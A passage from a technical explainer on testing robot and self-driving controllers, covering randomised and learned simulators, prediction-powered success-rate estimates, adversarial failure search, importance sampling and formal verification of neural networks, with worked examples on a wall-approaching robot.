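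In Jakobi's experiment, a Khepera robot less than six centimetres across had to travel along the first corridor of a T-shaped maze, where a light shone from one side, and turn towards that side at the junction. The simulator consisted of about 300 lines of code and did not model the junction. When the robot reached the end of the first corridor, the software turned it through 90 degrees and put it in the middle of a second one. This left a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening, so the simulator made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall sometimes high, sometimes low and sometimes random. It also varied the corridor width between 13 and 23 centimetres and ran the wheels up to a centimetre per second too fast or too slow.

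One evolved network made the correct turn in all 60 trials on the real Khepera. Twenty of these trials were in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in the simulation. Sixty trials without a failure support a failure rate of at most about 5 per cent, by the zero-failure bound.

In a second experiment, a camera-guided robot hanging from a gantry had to approach a white triangle and ignore a white square, under lamps that flashed at different frequencies. It succeeded in 195 of 200 trials, and one of the five failures happened while Jakobi's body blocked the light. Earlier controllers, evolved on the gantry robot itself, had been about 80 per cent reliable in good light and failed completely under the flashing lamps. The comparison is imperfect because Jakobi also had to switch to a different type of network. With the original type, no reliable controller evolved in the randomised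 simulator.

Whether the random values change during a trial or only between trials makes a large difference. In earlier work, Jakobi and colleagues had added extra noise at a constant level, and controllers evolved that depended on the noise and failed without it. The wall robot almost never crashes within 100 steps if the disturbance w takes a new random value at every step. The simulator could instead draw w once per run, still between −0.01 and 0.01, and hold it fixed, as if the floor had an unknown slope. Starting from 1.0 metre, the robot then hits the wall within 100 steps whenever w is below about −0.0063, which happens in 18 per cent of runs.

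A tester can therefore randomise parameters such as friction, mass and sensor delay, and treat each draw as a new trial. But the failure rate is then an average over the ranges that the tester chose. With slopes half as steep, none of the wall robot's runs would crash within 100 steps, and the tester could not tell from the test which range fits the building. Randomising parameters also doesn't help with effects that the simulator leaves out. Mouret and colleagues add that Jakobi gave no general method for deciding what to vary and how, and that this is especially hard for legged robots. If the variation is too great, no candidate does well and evolution makes no progress.

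### Learning where the simulator can be trusted

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux developed the transferability approach, which leaves the simulator unchanged and steers the search away from behaviour that the simulator models badly. They applied it to a quadruped robot.

1. A population of 40 gaits evolves in simulation for 200 generations.
2. Every 20 generations, the gait that differs most from the others also runs on the real robot. A motion-capture system records the path, and the software computes how far it departs from the simulated one.
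3. From these few comparisons, the software predicts the mismatch for every other candidate. It uses three features of the simulated run: distance covered, average body height and final heading.
4. Selection has two objectives, a long simulated distance and a small predicted mismatch.
5. At the end, the experimenters take the gait with the greatest distance among those whose predicted agreement is above a chosen threshold.

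This takes about ten real runs. Predicting where the simulator fails is easier than predicting how the robot will perform, because a few simple signs are often enough. For example, a body that bounces unrealistically high is a clear warning.

The gaits found this way covered similar distances in simulation and on the floor, and they outperformed every alternative on the real robot, including gaits evolved directly on it with 20 trials. They fell short of the best possible gait, which covers about 1.5 metres. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) cites a controller from the same approach that walked 1.19 metres in simulation and 1.09 in reality. The approach is a good way to find controllers, but a mismatch predicted from ten real runs is weak evidence about whether the winning controller is safe.

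Developers can also finish the selection on the physical robot. Mouret and colleagues took the best simulated gait and adjusted it in ten small steps on the hardware. The gait improved significantly but remained much worse than those from the transferability approach, presumably because the search started in the wrong region. Hardware also has its own peculiarities. Lehman and colleagues describe a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a real chip, which worked only at the temperatures in his laboratory and relied on manufacturing quirks of that chip.

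The real trials that pick the winner cannot also serve as evidence of its success rate, so it needs new ones afterwards.

### Correcting a simulated success rate with a few real runs

Robotics researchers usually run only 20 to 40 real trials per controller, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025). *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of work on robot hands, calculates that estimating a success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 trials in the worst case. Badithela and colleagues get more information from a small number of real trials by pairing them with simulated ones, a technique called prediction-powered inference.

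The tester draws n situations at random from the operating distribution, the probabilities with which situations arise in use. Each one is run twice, on the robot with outcome Y and in a simulated copy with outcome f, where 1 means success and 0 failure. A further N situations from the same distribution are run only in simulation. The estimate of the real success rate is

(average of f over the N simulated runs) + (average of Y − f over the n pairs)

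If the simulator is too optimistic by some amount on average, the first term is too high by that amount and the second term subtracts it again. The estimate is therefore right on average however bad the simulator is. A bad simulator only makes it less precise, as the variance shows:

σ²(f)/N + σ²(Y − f)/n

Suppose a controller succeeds in 90 per cent of 1,000 simulated runs. In 50 further situations, tried both ways, there are four in which it succeeds in simulation and fails on the robot, and none the other way round. The average difference is −4/50, or −8 percentage points, so the estimate is 82 per cent. The simulated part has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1/1,000 = 0.00009. Each difference is −1 or 0, with a variance of 0.08 − 0.08² = 0.0736, and dividing by 50 gives 0.00147. The paired runs thus account for 94 per cent of the total variance. The 95 per cent interval is roughly 82 ± 7.7 points,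 and a million simulated runs would shrink it only to ± 7.5. (With only four mismatches the usual normal approximation is crude, and Badithela and colleagues use a method that is valid for small samples.)

The 50 real runs alone would have given ± 10.6 points, so the simulator narrowed the interval here. Without it, the tester would need about 95 real runs to get the same precision. But the same −8 points could have come from seven situations in which only the simulated run succeeded and three in which only the real one did. The variance of the differences would then be 0.194 and the interval ± 12.3 points, which is wider than the interval from the real runs alone. Combining the two kinds of run narrows the interval only if Y − f varies less than Y.

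Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items and other objects. They ran 60 paired trials per experiment and gave partial credit for partly completed tasks. One controller had learned from 200 demonstrations with a single object, a tomato. The other was π0, a general-purpose controller that takes written instructions, and they had fine-tuned it on seven objects.

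| Controller | Real score | Simulated score, same cases | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one object | 0.246 | 0.188 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.825 | 0.820 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | 0.983 | 0.932 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

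In the last row, the simulated average is only five points off the real one, but the simulator was useless because the failures in simulation occurred in different cases from those on the robot. For the single-object controller, the simulator underestimated the real score by nearly a quarter, but it tended to show correctly which objects were hard, which was enough to save trials.

The guarantee holds only if both sets of situations come from the same distribution, a condition the experiments met only approximately. The real trials used about 120 physical objects, while the additional simulated runs used digital models from another collection. For π0 with four starting positions, the average simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the additional ones, which suggests that the additional objects were somewhat harder, a difference the correction cannot remove.

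Building a matching simulated scene for every real trial takes a lot of work. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which uses the same estimator, reconstructs the scenes from images. It assigns about 90% of the allowed error probability to the paired differences, where most of the uncertainty lies. *X4Val* (2026) uses a neural network to combine 5,000 simulated block-stacking runs with 100 real ones, without pairing them.

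Real trials are still necessary when failures are rare. If every simulated run succeeds and all 50 pairs agree, the variance formula gives an uncertainty of zero, which is wrong. By the zero-failure bound, the robot might still fail in almost 6 per cent of the situations in which the simulation succeeds, and more simulated runs cannot lower that figure. The correction also applies only to the controller that was tested. After further training or evolution in the same simulator, the old paired runs are weak evidence about the new version, which may depend on a different simulator error.

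### Simulators learned from video

General-purpose controllers such as π0 are hard to test in an ordinary simulator because somebody has to model every object and surface the robot might encounter. Several groups now use a learned world simulator instead, a video-generation model that takes the current camera images and the robot's commanded movement and generates the next images. The controller responds to these images, and the loop continues until a person or another AI model judges from the video whether the task succeeded.

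*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) compared such a model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot. The model accurately ranked eight versions of the controller across 80 combinations of scene and instruction. It also predicted which changes to a scene would lower the success rate most. Unfamiliar objects to pick up had the largest effect, followed by a new background, then stray soft toys on the table. Across these changes, the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but the predicted rates were too low in both familiar and altered scenes.

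The 2026 studies report even higher correlations. *RoboWorld* (2026) recreated the trials behind RoboArena, a public ranking of robot controllers based on real runs, and obtained a correlation of 0.989 across eight controllers, using 100 hours of computing on one high-end chip. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six controllers with 90 sessions each. Its test was easier in one respect, because the video model received the controller's whole sequence of actions along with the first image. The controller never had to react to generated images, so errors in them could not affect its actions.

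Predicted success rates can differ greatly from real ones even when the correlation between them is close to 1. Predictions of 30, 35 and 40 per cent for controllers that really succeed in 60, 70 and 80 per cent of runs have a correlation of exactly 1, because the points lie on a rising straight line. This hardly matters for choosing between controllers, but a safety claim depends on the rate itself. Simulation can also overestimate the rate. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), simulated scores were slightly higher than real ones in a comparison on four tasks with 20 starting positions each. Paired real trials could correct such a shift, and Badithela and colleagues suggest trying their method with video models.

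The high correlations also come largely from controllers that nobody had selected for doing well in the video model. Mouret and colleagues' simulator was accurate over part of its range too, and problems began when evolution searched the rest. *Interactive World Simulator* recommends using its video model to pick promising candidates without real-world experiments. With enough candidates, this also favors controllers that score well because of the simulator's errors.

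## Searching for failures instead of waiting for them

In random testing, nearly all runs cover situations that the robot handles easily. The robot driving towards a wall can crash within 100 steps, but with random disturbances a tester would need more than a trillion runs to expect one crash. Falsification searches for such a run directly. Corso and colleagues define it as finding disturbances that make the system break its specification, and they call the resulting run a counterexample.

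### Giving every run a score

To make progress, a search for failures needs a measure of how close each harmless run came to failing. Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities, provides one called a robustness score. The score is positive if the run satisfied the safety rule and negative if it violated the rule, and its size shows by how much.

At a single moment, the score of the condition d > 0 is simply d. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher. "Always" takes the lowest score over time, because one bad moment breaks the rule. "Eventually" takes the highest, because one good moment is enough. For the wall robot, over 100 steps:

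score of □ (d > 0) = the smallest value of d

score of ◇ (d < 0.7) = the largest value of 0.7 − d

Without disturbances, a robot that starts at 1.0 metre glides to about 0.50 and stops, so it scores +0.50 on the first rule and +0.20 on the second.

Units can distort the score when a rule combines several quantities. Corso and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The score at each moment is the larger of the two margins. At 700 feet horizontally and 250 vertically, the margins are 200 and 150, so the score reflects only the horizontal distance. But the aircraft are safe mainly because of their vertical separation, which is two and a half times its limit. Dividing each margin by its own limit gives 0.4 and 1.5, so the score then reflects the vertical distance.

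Scores are also useful without a search. In *ROVER*, Sakano, An and colleagues propose that a regulator who cannot look inside a controller should score its recorded runs against a list of rules and tell the designers which rules need work. They tried this on a simulated racing game and a small TurtleBot3 robot, with three rules for each and 100 recorded runs per controller in the game. After retraining with adjusted rewards, the pass rates rose by an average of 39.5 percentage points, but the worst score stayed the same for three of the six rules. Their summary gives the average rise as 43.8 points, apparently because it counts a rise from 9 to 36 per cent as 53 points.

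Their figures also show how an average score can mislead. In the racing game, 70 per cent of the first controller's runs broke the speed limit, by about 11 km/h on average, yet the average score was only −0.13 because the other runs stayed far below the limit. For the rule about staying on the track, the published averages are consistent with a score that takes only two values, +1 and −19. Such a score only records a pass or fail, so a search could not use it to tell a near miss from a safe run.

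Sakano and colleagues state that they do not address coverage or rare events, so the worst run in their data is only the worst that happened to occur.

### Driving the score down

For the wall robot, a search can adjust 101 numbers: the starting distance and the disturbance w at each of the 100 steps. If the search begins with a starting distance of 1.0 metre and every w at zero, the score is 0.50 metres. Changing only the disturbance at step 50 to −0.01 lowers the score to 0.493 metres, because nothing pushes the robot back once it is below half a metre. The same change at step 10 lowers the score by less than a thousandth of a millimetre, because the controller has 90 steps to correct it.

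The search therefore sets the late disturbances to −0.01 first. Once the last 51 are all at −0.01, the score is negative and the search has found a counterexample. The robot is now within half a metre of the wall for much of the run, so earlier disturbances start to affect the score too. If the search continues, it ends with w = −0.01 at every step and a score of −0.33 (the simulation lets the robot carry on through the wall). No change towards −0.01 raises the score, so the search cannot get stuck before it reaches those values. Trying each disturbance at both extremes takes about 200 runs.

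Random noise would have to be more than nine standard deviations from its mean to do the same, because there are at most 83 steps in which it can move the robot the last half metre.

A search on the second rule moves in the opposite direction and settles on a start at 1.2 metres with w = +0.01 throughout, where the score is still +0.10. No counterexample exists in this case, but the search alone cannot prove that.

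### Four kinds of search

Most controllers react to disturbances in more complicated ways than this one, and the score may have many local minima where a simple search gets stuck. Testers have several methods for dealing with this.

An evolutionary search can test a controller by evolving sequences of disturbances, favouring those that bring the robot closest to failure. The controller itself need not have been evolved. Mazouni and colleagues describe two systems that test neural network controllers this way and save every failing case they find. The search is not guaranteed to find the worst case, but according to Corso and colleagues it can work well with very large input spaces, and testers have used it on collision-avoidance software for several aircraft at once.

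The cross-entropy method works with a probability distribution over disturbances instead of a population. It samples a batch of disturbances, runs the robot with each, fits the distribution to those that gave the lowest scores, and repeats. If real failures are too rare, it starts with a looser definition of failure. For the wall robot, it might first count any approach closer than 0.45 metres as a failure, then lower the limit.

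Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model that predicts the scores of untried runs and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, then picks the most promising run to try next. This is worth the effort when each run takes a lot of time or money. The usual model works poorly with many variables, so a tester would probably describe the wall robot's disturbances with two or three numbers instead of 100. These could include a slope and the step at which it begins.

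Reinforcement learning can train an adversary, a second policy that observes the situation and chooses the next disturbance. Against the wall robot, the adversary only has to learn "always push towards the wall", which works for a run of any length. Corso and colleagues recommend this approach for long runs and for simulators that are themselves random, but warn that it can need very many runs and that the training can be brittle.

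All four methods can exploit errors in the simulator, just as evolved controllers do. The consequences are milder in testing, because the tester loses only the time needed to replay a false counterexample on the robot. A simulator error that hides a real failure is worse, because the tester has no counterexample to replay.

### The most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable failure, because engineers may dismiss a counterexample that requires an extremely unlikely sequence of disturbances. In the version Corso and colleagues describe, the adversary's reward at each step is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it applied, and it receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure.

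If the wall robot's disturbances are uniformly distributed, every permitted sequence is equally likely, so no crash is more likely than another. If they instead follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, 5.8 millimetres, the most likely crash from 1.0 metre involves only small pushes early in the approach, when the controller would undo most of their effect. From about step 26, every push is just under 7 millimetres. This result is more useful to an engineer than a run of maximum pushes because it shows that a slight but persistent slope is the danger.

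### Getting a failure rate from a biased test

A search that provokes failures cannot simply count them, because they occur far more often in the test than in use. Importance sampling corrects for this. If p(x) is the probability density of the disturbances x in use and q(x) is their density in the test, the estimated failure rate from N runs is

(1/N) × the sum of p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) over the runs i that failed

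A failure that the test made 100 times as likely counts as one hundredth of a failure.

Suppose the wall robot always starts at 1.0 metre on a floor with a constant slope. In each run, the slope moves the robot by the same amount every step, and that amount is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 2.1 millimetres. The robot crashes within 100 steps if the slope pulls it towards the wall by more than about 6.3 millimetres per step, which is three standard deviations. This happens in 0.135 per cent of runs. In 10,000 ordinary runs a tester would see 13 or 14 crashes on average, and the estimated crash rate would have a relative standard error of 27 per cent.

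If the tester shifts the mean of the slopes to 6.3 millimetres towards the wall, half the runs crash. A crash at 6.3 millimetres then counts as 0.011 of a crash, because that slope is 0.011 times as likely in use as in the test. A crash at 8.4 millimetres counts as 0.00055. The average of these weighted results is still 0.135 per cent, but 46 runs now give the precision that took 10,000 before.

The shifted test can underestimate the failure rate if it almost never produces one kind of failure. Suppose the robot also tips over on floors that slope at least as steeply away from the wall. The true failure rate is then 0.27 per cent. In the shifted test, such floors are six standard deviations from the mean and turn up about once in a billion runs. The tester will almost certainly report 0.135 per cent, half the true rate, and the results will look consistent. The formula is still right on average,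 because the one run in a billion would count as more than 700,000 failures, but a tester with 46 runs is extremely unlikely to see it.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that this can happen and demonstrate it on a problem with two separate failure regions. With a single bell-shaped distribution, the cross-entropy method found only one of them. Its estimates were about 50 per cent too low, while in most cases its own error measure stayed below 5 per cent. A mixture of two such distributions gave good estimates, but in practice nobody knows in advance how many regions there are.

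One method encloses the failure region in a slightly larger one and estimates the probability of the larger region, which gives an upper bound on the probability of failure. The guarantee holds only if every disturbance more extreme than one that causes failure also causes failure. Pushes towards the wall meet this condition for the hand-written wall controller, but a learned controller might fail under a moderate push and cope with a stronger one.

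### Testing cars in hostile traffic

The largest reductions in testing effort so far have been for self-driving cars. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding traffic in a simulator to act as an adversary, making dangerous moves at well-chosen moments. Most moments in traffic carry no risk and give the adversary nothing to learn from, so the team removed them from the training data. In a related experiment, this method discarded 99.3 per cent of the time steps, and the adversary learned to cause crashes where ordinary reinforcement learning had failed.

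On a simulated two-lane highway, estimating the crash rate to within 30 per cent took 190 million tests in natural traffic and an average of 91,000 in the trained traffic, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. The car crashed in 0.32 per cent of tests in the trained traffic, compared with 0.000016 per cent in natural traffic, so each provoked crash counted, on average, as about one twenty-thousandth of a crash. Across all the experiments, the speed-ups ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 times.

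These estimates deserve more trust than most because Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million tests in natural traffic and got matching rates. The comparison was possible only because the tests were short and simulated. Feng and colleagues also tried a training scheme in which the adversary learned from the traffic it was currently generating. This adversary caused more and more crashes, but the estimated crash rate was too low, so ranking the tests by the number of crashes they provoked would have favored the worse one.

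Researchers have since extended the method from stretches of highway to whole trips through a simulated town. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, ran about 3,500 laps with Autoware Universe and estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The earlier TeraSim estimate for this software was 4.16. Both parts of the new study use the same rule for the weights, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out in full in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. The weight of a lap is the product of one ratio per time step. Such a product could vary wildly over a long trip, but most of the ratios are 1 because only one vehicle at a time departs from natural behaviour, and only at critical moments.

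The laps also exposed faults that nobody had been looking for. In one small roundabout, the car planned a path around a vehicle that was edging in, then stopped and stayed there. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular positions relative to each other. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. The simulator gave the software the true positions of all other vehicles, so the crash rate does not account for errors by cameras or other sensors.

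### Tests built from scenarios

Many car makers prefer to test a catalogue of difficult situations, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping out. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) traces this scenario-based testing to the PEGASUS project. Engineers describe a situation in words, put the description into a form that software can read, give each quantity a range, and pick exact values to run. For a cut-in, these might be a gap of 12 metres and a speed difference of 3 metres per second.

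A pass rate on such a catalogue is not a failure rate, because the catalogue does not reflect how often each situation arises. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, write the overall failure probability per scenario as

θ = θ₁P₁ + θ₂P₂ + … + θₙPₙ

where θᵢ is the failure probability within scenario type i and Pᵢ is that type's share of actual driving. Without the shares, even a catalogue with complete coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown.

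They also question whether targeted tests are always better at finding faults. Suppose a car has one fault, which shows up in 1 per cent of the cases within one of ten scenario types, and 1,000 tests are available. Dividing the tests equally gives that type 100 tests and a 63 per cent chance of finding the fault. Testing 1,000 random driving scenarios instead would have only a 10 per cent chance of finding it if that type makes up 1 per cent of driving, but a more than 99 per cent chance if it makes up half.

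Finding more faults does not necessarily make the car much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite an old study of IBM software in which more than 60 per cent of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A search that is good at finding such faults can keep developers busy without reducing the failure rate much.

### When the search finds nothing

The zero-failure bound does not apply to a search that ends after a million runs without a negative score. The bound requires independent runs from the operating distribution, but the runs in a search are chosen to find failures. Without an argument about the untried runs, a search that finds no failures puts no limit on the failure probability.

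Searches can still miss failures. In one comparison, gradient attacks, which use a neural network's derivatives to look for bad inputs, missed a third of the violations. In an extreme hypothetical case, a wall controller works perfectly except when the distance reading falls within a band a thousandth of a millimetre wide near 0.83 metres, where it commands a speed that drives the robot into the wall. A run that just misses the band scores as well as any other, so the scores can't guide the search towards it. Random testing would hit the band about once in 33,000 runs.

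Testers can instead try to cover the space of possible runs, but even two possible values for each of the wall robot's 100 disturbances give about 10³⁰ sequences. Any practical test leaves some runs untested, so the tester needs a reason to believe that those runs are safe too.

Besides the simulated laps, Liu and colleagues' framework tests 14 driving skills with a few dozen cases each. It counts a passed case as evidence that the system can also handle similar cases, within a narrower range when the case is harder. In their example of a car cutting in, they assume that the probability of a hidden failure within this range is zero. Autoware Universe passed all 36 cut-in cases and 6 of the 14 skills. But the roundabout fault appeared only at particular relative positions, and the zero-probability assumption treats such failures as impossible.

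A tester who knows how quickly the score can change between runs can replace the assumption with a calculation. Suppose the original wall robot starts at 1.0 metre on a constant slope and runs for 60 steps. Its controller never amplifies a difference between two runs, so if their slopes differ by 0.05 millimetres per step, their final distances from the wall differ by at most 3 millimetres. A tester who tries 201 slopes, from −10 to +10 millimetres per step at intervals of 0.1, finds a lowest score of 70 millimetres. Every untried slope in that range is within 0.05 millimetres per step of a tried one, so none can bring the robot closer than 67 millimetres to the wall. For a neural network, someone must first derive such a limit from the weights, and for the controller with the faulty band the limit would be far too loose to be useful.

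## Proving what a neural network will output

A search that finds no failures does not show what happens on inputs it never tried. For neural network controllers, software can determine which commands the network could produce from any sensor reading in a given range. This analysis covers a single evaluation of the network, from one reading to one command, but not what the command then does to the robot.

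### The query

An engineer supplies the network N, a precondition P that defines which inputs count, and a condition Q that describes the outputs the rule forbids. The verifier then looks for an input x such that

P(x) and Q(N(x)) are both true.

Any such x is a counterexample, and running the network on it once confirms it. If the verifier shows that no such x exists, the rule holds for every input that P allows. Tools report SAT (satisfiable) when they find a counterexample and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) when they prove that there is none.

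One of Amir and colleagues' queries for their Turtlebot networks concerns an obstacle straight ahead. Under P, the front distance sensor reads between 13.5 and 18.5 centimetres and the other six read at least 20, so the robot has room to turn. The target may lie in any direction, but the robot has not reached it yet. The network scores three actions (forward, left and right) and the robot takes the one with the highest score, so Q is "forward scores highest". A robot that drives forward from such a position hits the obstacle within two steps.

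A verifier is sound if every rule it reports as proved is true in the model. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the rule or returns a counterexample. Random testing is not complete, because it cannot prove a rule.

### Splitting into cases and propagating bounds

The Turtlebot networks consist of weighted sums and ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, x), so it passes positive values on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A controller with two such units might be

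N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

where x is the distance to a wall, between 0 and 2 metres, and N(x) is the commanded speed in metres per second. The command equals the distance up to 1 metre and stays at 1 beyond that. Suppose the rule is that it must never exceed 1.5.

One way to prove this is to split the problem into cases. Each unit is either on, when its output equals its input, or off, when its output is zero. For each on-off pattern, the network is a linear formula. With both units on, x is at least 1 and N(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. With only ReLU(x) on, x lies between 0 and 1 and N(x) = x. With both off, x and N(x) are 0. ReLU(x − 1) cannot be on alone, because x would have to be below 0 and above 1. The output is at most 1 in every case, so the rule holds.

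In a larger network, a linear-programming solver can check each case, but every additional hidden unit doubles the number of cases. A Turtlebot network with 32 hidden units has about four billion cases, and a network with 300 has about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Bound propagation passes ranges through the network instead of listing the cases. For x between 0 and 2, ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2] and ReLU(x − 1) in [0, 1], so their difference lies in [−1, 2]. This range is correct but too wide to prove the rule. Plain intervals do not record that both terms depend on the same x, so the upper bound of 2 combines x = 2 in the first term with x ≤ 1 in the second. No input produces an output of 2, so the bound is not a counterexample to the rule either.

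Splitting the input range at x = 1 helps. On the left half, ReLU(x − 1) is zero and interval arithmetic gives [0, 1]. On the right half it still gives [0, 2], because it treats the two terms as independent. If the software keeps the terms as formulas instead of ranges, the right half becomes x − (x − 1), which is exactly 1. Together, the halves then give the true range, [0, 1].

Formulas can also replace a unit that might be either on or off. If its input z lies between a negative number ℓ and a positive number u, then

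αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

for any α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph, and the lower line passes through zero with a slope that the verifier may choose. In the example, z = x − 1 runs from −1 to 1, so ReLU(x − 1) lies between α(x − 1) and x/2. Subtracting these from x shows that N(x) is at least x/2, hence never negative, and at most x − α(x − 1). With α = 0 this upper bound reaches 2, with α = ½ it reaches 1.5, and with α = 1 it is 1 everywhere. A good choice of slope therefore gives the true range without any splitting.

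### How a modern verifier combines them

The verifier α,β-CROWN, which Li and colleagues explain in their tutorial, works backwards from the output, replacing each uncertain unit with straight lines that bound it, until only the network's inputs remain. This gives a single linear bound on the whole network, whose lowest value over a box of inputs is easy to compute. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. The α refers to the lines' adjustable slopes, which the software tunes to tighten the bound, and the β refers to a method for adding case splits to the same calculation.

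The software usually starts with an attack, which follows the network's gradient from many starting points in search of a violation. A single counterexample disproves the rule. If the attack finds none, one pass of bound propagation may prove the rule. Otherwise the software uses branch and bound, which cuts the box in two, bounds each half, discards the halves it has proved and cuts the rest again. If time runs out first, the result is "unknown".

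The lines fit more closely on smaller boxes, and more units stay on or off across each box, so repeated cutting usually settles the query. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. But cutting each input's range into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes for a network with five inputs and a billion for a Turtlebot network with nine. This approach is infeasible for a camera image with thousands of pixels. For large ReLU networks, many tools therefore split the problem by whether individual units are on or off, instead of cutting up the inputs.

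Neither technique requires the function to be a neural network. α,β-CROWN can bound formulas that include multiplication, sines and exponentials, so it can also bound a network combined with a model of the robot. It accepts only boxes as input ranges, so engineers have to rewrite a condition on a round or irregular region as a condition on the box around it.

### Why no method is fast on every network

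Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Solutions to problems in this class are easy to check, and a fast algorithm for any one of the problems would give fast algorithms for all of them. Linear programming can find a counterexample quickly once it is known which ReLUs are on and which are off, so the hard part is finding that pattern.

The proof of hardness turns a logic puzzle into a network. In 3-SAT, the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause might be "a or not b or c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

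1 − ReLU(b − a − c)

is 1 if this clause holds and 0 if it fails. Network inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, but x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1, so a second output can reject all other values. A network that adds up these expressions has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle fast.

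Verification tools can answer some queries quickly even though the problem is NP-complete. The annual competition for these tools includes 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Four tools answered all of them correctly within the limit of about 100 seconds per network.

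A stronger claim, that the time needed in the worst case must grow exponentially with the number of units, relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, describes how OpenAI's AI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, and Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The stronger claim has therefore lost its support, but the NP-completeness result never depended on the hypothesis.

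### From days to seconds

Much of this work started from Reluplex, a verifier that Guy Katz and colleagues presented in 2017. Reluplex first solves the linear part of the problem, ignoring the ReLU rule that each unit must output max(0, x), and then repairs the units that break the rule. It splits a unit into cases only if repeated repairs fail to fix it.

Katz and colleagues tried formal verification on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of its 45 networks has five inputs describing the two aircraft, 300 ReLU units and five outputs, which are scores for the turning advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Under one rule, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Of the ten rules, four apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 queries.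 The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

In the 2026 competition, three tools each settled all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. One of the three, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 46. Faster hardware accounts for part of the improvement.

α,β-CROWN won the competition, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94 per cent. Its results on five groups of networks show that size alone is a poor guide to difficulty:

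| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Object recognition with a moving camera | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition with binary weights | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

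The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet16 but much harder to verify, partly because they contain operations more complicated than ReLU. Some of the VGGNet16 queries let only a single pixel change. The moving-camera networks are the closest to robotics, but their queries cover camera shifts of around a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of a few ten-thousandths of a degree, much less than a robot's camera moves between two frames.

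Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. One group of queries came from a program that rewrites a network to have more units that might be on or off, without changing its outputs. The top two tools settled all 120 of these queries, but PyRAT settled only 94.

Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network, but they cannot check a proof this way, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT claimed to prove all 200 vision-transformer queries, while no other tool managed more than 123. The 77 extra proofs may be genuine, but the competition's results cannot confirm them. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, and a false proof would be hard to expose on this benchmark because its designers had removed most images for which an attack finds a counterexample.

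α,β-CROWN had one wrong answer, in a group of queries with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers produced it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every claimed proof in a form that a separate program can check. (Rounding errors are another concern, since many proofs assume exact arithmetic.)

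### 780 robot controllers

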